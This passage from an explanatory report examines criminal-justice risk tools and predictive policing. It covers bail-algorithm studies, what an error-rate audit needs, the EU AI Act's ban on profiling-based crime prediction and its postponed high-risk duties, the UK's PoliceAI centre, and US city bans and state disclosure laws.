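3. The remaining 80 include 12 who missed court, against 15 for the strict judge.

With the same number of people in jail, the program has done better than the strict judge, and nobody had to guess an outcome. But this method tests only whom to detain from among people a judge released. Estimating how many more people a court could safely release requires predicting how defendants whom judges held would have behaved. The headline figure of 41.9% therefore rests on the assumption that they would have behaved much like released people with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains when they varied that assumption, though the size of those gains is uncertain.

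The Dane County trial avoids the problem by giving the judge scores in randomly chosen cases, so the comparison doesn't require guessing what any individual would have done. The cases with and without scores should contain about the same proportion of people who would fail if released without cash bail. If equal-sized groups show 30 failures without scores and 25 with them, the judge must have required cash bail from about five more of the people who would have failed when scores were available. The total number of cash bail decisions in each group is known, so subtracting those five from the difference in totals gives the difference in unnecessary cash bail.

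### Why the gains shrink in use

The New York simulation assumed that the court would always follow the program, but real judges often don't. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and several called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes this more to how the courts worked than to distrust of algorithms. Counties handled presentence reports differently, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of protest, and the information did not always reach judges in a useful form.

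Most judges may not make better decisions by ignoring a tool. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. In Dane County, by contrast, the recommendations alone did worse than the judge, but both results could be true of different tools and courts. The bail study also suggests that a rule against overrides would prevent many bad decisions and some very good ones.

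Kentucky later bypassed judges by automatically releasing low-level arrestees without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Detention fell far more than it did under the 2011 law, which gave judges a score and a recommendation. Because missed hearings also rose, the drop doesn't prove that anyone predicted behaviour better. A court willing to accept more missed hearings may reduce detention more with a simple release rule than with a more accurate score that judges can set aside.

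## Audits, laws and bans

An agency deciding whether to keep using a risk tool needs to know how often the tool is wrong and about whom. It can learn this only if it keeps the right records, which few of the laws on these tools require.

### What an audit needs

An audit for misclassification compares a tool's forecasts with what then happened, separately for each group of people. The audit requires five kinds of information, and many of the agencies described earlier lacked at least one.

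| What the auditor needs | Why | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts saved on the day the tool made them | A score recalculated later may include the very arrest it was meant to predict | Outsiders got PredPol's forecasts only because they were on an unsecured server |
| Outcomes for everyone scored | Flagged people alone give the precision, but not the false positive or false negative rate | Nobody appears to have published them for Pasco County's list |
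| Each person's sex, ethnicity and other groups | Without these, there is nothing to compare | The Dutch probation service never asked about ethnicity |
| The threshold that staff really used | Otherwise the error rates describe a cut-off that nobody applied | Chicago's headquarters staff adjusted the list by hand |
| The code and indicators for each version | Without these, nobody can find a fault or rerun the tool | Reviewers in Bristol could not find them |

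For a place-based tool, the auditor also needs to know where officers went, and whether each incident came from a resident or an officer.

An agency that has the data needed for an audit may still not share it. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two prediction tasks, one of them recidivism, with three kinds of access: summary statistics, individual records with the tool's outputs, and individual records without those outputs. They found that trimming or anonymising individual records could make comparisons between groups unreliable.

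Swapping group labels to protect privacy can make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 30% of non-offenders in group A and 10% in group B, and the groups are the same size. If the agency swaps the group label of one person in ten before releasing the data, an auditor will find rates of about 28% and 12%, so the gap will look like 16 points instead of 20. If it swaps one label in four, the gap will look like 10 points. The agency can avoid this by releasing summary statistics calculated from the original records, but then the auditor has to trust the agency's calculations.

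Audits can also miss real differences between groups when they cover too few people. To have a good chance of telling a false positive rate of 20% from one of 25%, an auditor needs about 1,100 non-offenders in each group. With only 50 in a group, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points. A small force can therefore report "no significant difference" between ethnic groups even if its tool wrongly flags one group more often, so the public learns very little from that result.

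An adequate test would state, for each group and at the threshold in use:

- how many people the tool scored, how many it flagged and how many had the outcome
- the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, with margins of error
- how often people with each score had the outcome, which tests calibration
- the same figures with an outcome label that depends less on where police look, such as serious violence
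- what officials did to the people flagged, and how many people have no known outcome because they were in custody

Comparing average scores, as Avon and Somerset's bias check does, gives none of these.

### The EU's ban on some individual forecasts

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the best-known ban. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited certain systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the Commission's reading of it, which does not bind the courts. The ban applies only if three conditions all hold:

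1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. Vendors and police forces can both break the rule. A simple points table may not count as AI at all.
2. The system assesses the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence. This leaves out companies and administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. On its wording, it also leaves out forecasts of who will become a victim.
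3. The assessment rests solely on profiling the person, or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

The Act uses "profiling" as EU data protection law does, to mean the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's behaviour, finances or movements. This covers a system that builds a profile of past terrorists and checks a particular person against it. The Act's examples of personal characteristics include nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

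Most of the argument over the ban will be about the word "solely", because a vendor could try to avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile. The Commission says any element beyond the profile has to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and that the clearest examples are verifiable facts established beforehand.

It gives three examples of systems that are probably illegal. One predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another uses details such as dual nationality and number of children to search all taxpayers for likely criminals. The third scores children on their risk of future violence or property crime, and raises a child's score if a sibling or friend has a high one.

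The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Commission's example is a suspected armed robbery, where police know that two people have discussed buying guns online and use software to combine their vehicles' movements with location data. The Commission also cites a 2022 ruling on air passenger data, in which the EU's Court of Justice required a person to review each automated match, partly to catch false positives.

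The Commission interprets this exemption broadly. Its reading would allow a judge to use a tool much like COMPAS, trained on criminal history, age group, social behaviour, income and employment, when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. A court could well read the exemption more narrowly, because its wording is about whether someone was involved in a crime, whereas a bail tool forecasts a crime that has not happened. Under the current guidelines, income can count against a person once a criminal case exists, even though the ban treats debt as a suspect basis for prediction.

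Place-based forecasts fall outside the ban because they don't assess an individual. The Commission's examples include software that scores districts for burglary or knife crime to guide patrols. But if a system uses a neighbourhood's score to judge someone who lives there, the Commission treats it as person-based.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the guidelines don't explain where national security ends and law enforcement begins. A system sold for both purposes has to comply, but one that a counter-terrorism agency builds for itself may be exempt.

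The main limit of Article 5(1)(d) is that it regulates what a forecast is based on but not how often it is wrong. It would ban an accurate prediction based only on a personal profile, but allow one that is wrong nine times out of ten if it also draws on a real conviction. Chicago's first Strategic Subject List would probably have fallen outside the ban because it estimated who would be murdered, although police then used it to look for suspects.

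### High-risk duties and their postponement

An individual risk tool used by police that the ban does not cover normally counts as "high-risk". The developer must then manage its risks, check the training data for bias and document how it works. The agency using it must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule it. These duties are much closer to the audit described above.

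The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, also delayed the duties for these tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Tools already in use by then are covered only once their design changes significantly, though tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A force that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before the duties apply. It would also have a reason to leave a flawed tool alone, since a major redesign would make the duties apply sooner.

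The amendment does help with one of the obstacles to audits. Its Article 4a lets developers and agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data would do. Nobody may pass the data to other parties, and the holder must delete them once the bias is corrected or their retention period ends. These conditions protect the people in the files, but they make it hard for an outside auditor to check the result or for anyone to repeat the test a few years later, so the agency would largely be checking its own work. The article permits agencies that only use a tool to look for bias, but does not require them to.

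### England and Wales: guidance and a new centre

England and Wales have no law specifically about police use of AI, according to Statewatch's *Growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, but general equality and data protection law applies. Each chief officer decides which tools their force uses, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

Voluntary rules have produced little. All chief constables have signed a covenant promising transparent and accountable use of AI, but the government's public register of algorithms held only two records from police forces when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered an information request about it (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*). *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) describes an ethics group that Avon and Somerset Police set up to review its models. As of 2023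 the group had not met, because the force had identified no models with potential ethical issues. It is unclear how the force could have known this without asking the group. William Webster, the national commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, told Statewatch that his office had found no evidence of forces following the national model for buying new technology.

The UK government's response is PoliceAI, a national centre launched in June 2026 and hosted by the College of Policing, the professional body for police. Its laboratory will test and compare AI products so that 43 forces don't each have to. The government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* promises independent tests for accuracy and bias. This could be a large improvement, because few forces have the staff to run the audit described above.

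PoliceAI has no power to stop a force using a tool. The government says PoliceAI won't judge whether using a tool is ethical, and that chief officers will still decide whether to use it. PoliceAI's first-year priorities are software for case files, evidence disclosure, CCTV and crime recording, with pilots of transcription and translation. Crime forecasting isn't among them, so it may test the models most likely to misclassify people last.

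PoliceAI will also publish a register of the tools that forces use, listing each tool's purpose, its risks and how the force limits them. The government promised a first version by autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. The register is expected to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch points out that these could allow details to be withheld on grounds of investigations, commercial interests or national security. The government "expects" chief constables to fill in the register and says it will act if they don't. The promised entries do not include error rates, though a force could add them.

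Human review is the safeguard that officials mention most. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that, according to Northumbria University's mapping project, the "human in the loop" often exists in name only. The researchers also found that people may stop checking a tool as it becomes nearly perfect. Crime forecasts are far less accurate than that, so nominal review is the bigger concern for predictive policing.

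The rules may still change. The UK government has committed to legislation that would require the data protection regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), members of Parliament opened an investigation on 25 November 2026 into police technology and whether it delivers what forces expect.

### The United States: cities, states and federal agencies

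Rules in the United States vary by place. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to use PredPol, became the first in the country to ban predictive policing. New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within a year. These bans go further than the EU's because they cover forecasts about places as well as people.

When a city bans predictive policing software, its police still have their crime records and patrol habits. Officers can still decide where to patrol from a density map or from memory, which may skew patrols in much the same way. City councils also do not control the courts, so a defendant in that city can still get a risk score at a bail hearing.

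States have mostly chosen disclosure. California's law on pretrial tools, quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), requires agencies to publish every item in a tool and its weight, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a client's score and find a mistake. The state's Judicial Council must also report each year on outcomes and potential biases, including how many people of each race, sex and ZIP code got each risk level and, if feasible, any disparate effect by income. Risk levels by race can't reveal unequal errors unless the report also links them to what happened afterwards. Outside researchers can get individual records only under contract and with the data anonymised. This is sensible for privacy but could run into the problem that Zaccour and colleagues found.

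A 2019 Idaho law bars developers of pretrial tools from claiming trade secrecy and lets defendants inspect the calculation behind their own score. Since the *Loomis* ruling, Wisconsin judges must see written warnings about a COMPAS score, but neither rule requires anyone to measure the tools' errors.

Federal AI policy applies only to federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. A points scale such as PATTERN might not count as AI under this policy, even though its errors can lengthen a prison stay.

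### Whether to ban the tools, manage them or test them first

Campaigners for a ban argue that testing cannot fix these tools. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for governments to ban predictive profiling in law enforcement, welfare and migration, including simple rules-based systems and those where a human makes the decision. Its main scientific argument is that developers have to rely on stand-ins such as rearrest, because good enough data "does not and will never exist". It adds that profiling makes people actual suspects on the basis of statistics, as happened with Chicago's list.

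The point about stand-ins is strong for drug offences and much weaker for serious violence. Amnesty International also calls the tools "consistently inaccurate" without comparing them to the people who would decide in their place. Judges and officers misclassify people too, and their hunches can't be audited. Supporters of a full ban would have to show that unaided decisions are better, or rely on the principle that the state should not treat people as suspects for what they might do. The argument from principle is more secure because a more accurate tool would not defeat it.

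Police leaders argue that they can manage the problems and shouldn't have to wait for Parliament. In a June 2026 speech that Cardoso quotes, Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, objected to waiting for a new law before adopting each new tool and pointed out that criminals face no procurement or data protection rules. Alex Murray, director of PoliceAI, promises in the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* that PoliceAI will explain how its chosen tools work and how it evaluates them. The government says evaluation can give confidence that bias "has been minimised", which implies that some will remain.

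This position is reasonable if forces measure what remains, but Avon and Somerset's record suggests they may not. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the security think tank RUSI, argues that the government's wider plans may also make measurement harder. Ministers want to cut police paperwork, but forecasting models learn from the records officers fill in, and patchy records can lead them to find false patterns.

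Cardoso, who works at the civil liberties group Liberty, accepts that a new statute for each technology would be impractical. She proposes one overarching law and a regulator with the power to enforce it. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks for mandatory independent testing before deployment, continuous monitoring, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, and a right for people to know about and challenge AI-assisted decisions. Cardoso also wants the government to fund a tool only if the police force shows that it is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. Such a condition might have mattered in Chicago, where federal grants helped to pay for the list.

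A police force can test a tool before using it by saving each score without showing it to any officer, then comparing the scores with what happens later. Because nobody acts on the scores, they cannot lead to extra policing and arrests that would seem to confirm them. The test takes two years if the outcome is rearrest within two years. A quicker way is to run the tool on the records as they stood two years ago and check its forecasts against events since then, but this works only if the force kept the old version of its files.

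A silent run can't show whether officers would harass the people flagged, or whether a patrol map's results would start to influence its later predictions, so monitoring has to continue after launch. The regulator would also have to define "discriminatory". COMPAS would have passed a limit on differences in precision but failed one on differences in false positive rates, and few useful tools would pass both. Parliament or the regulator would need to choose a measure for each use, preferably before seeing the results.

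### Which errors each rule would catch

The table shows how the rules apply to the main problems found in the tools so far. The entries for the EU's high-risk duties and for PoliceAI are forecasts, because neither has yet been applied to a crime-prediction tool.

| Problem | EU ban | EU high-risk duties | PoliceAI tests | California's pretrial law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most flags for a rare crime are wrong | No | Probably | If it tests forecasting tools | Partly |
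| Error rates differ between groups | No | Probably | If it tests forecasting tools | Partly |
| Arrests misrepresent who offends | No | Partly | Unlikely | No |
| The software miscalculates scores, as OxRec's did | No | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Patrol maps feed on their own results | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| Officers harass people on a list | No | Partly | No | No |

Every entry in the EU ban's column is "no" because the ban has a different purpose, which is to stop a state from treating someone as a likely criminal based on a profile alone. That is worth preventing even when the profile predicts well. The ban would spare some people from being wrongly flagged, but only by removing the whole tool.

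Patrol maps are the largest gap in regulation. The EU AI Act's ban and its high-risk category for individual risk assessment both exclude them, and California's law covers only defendants. Only city bans deal with them directly. A less burdensome rule would require police forces to keep patrol logs and record the source of each incident, so that an auditor could look for a feedback loop.

Arrest labels are the hardest problem for regulators, because tests against police records cannot show where arrests misrepresent offending. A rule could at least require a second test with a label that depends less on the police, and exclude drug possession from the outcome a tool predicts. None of the rules in the table does either.
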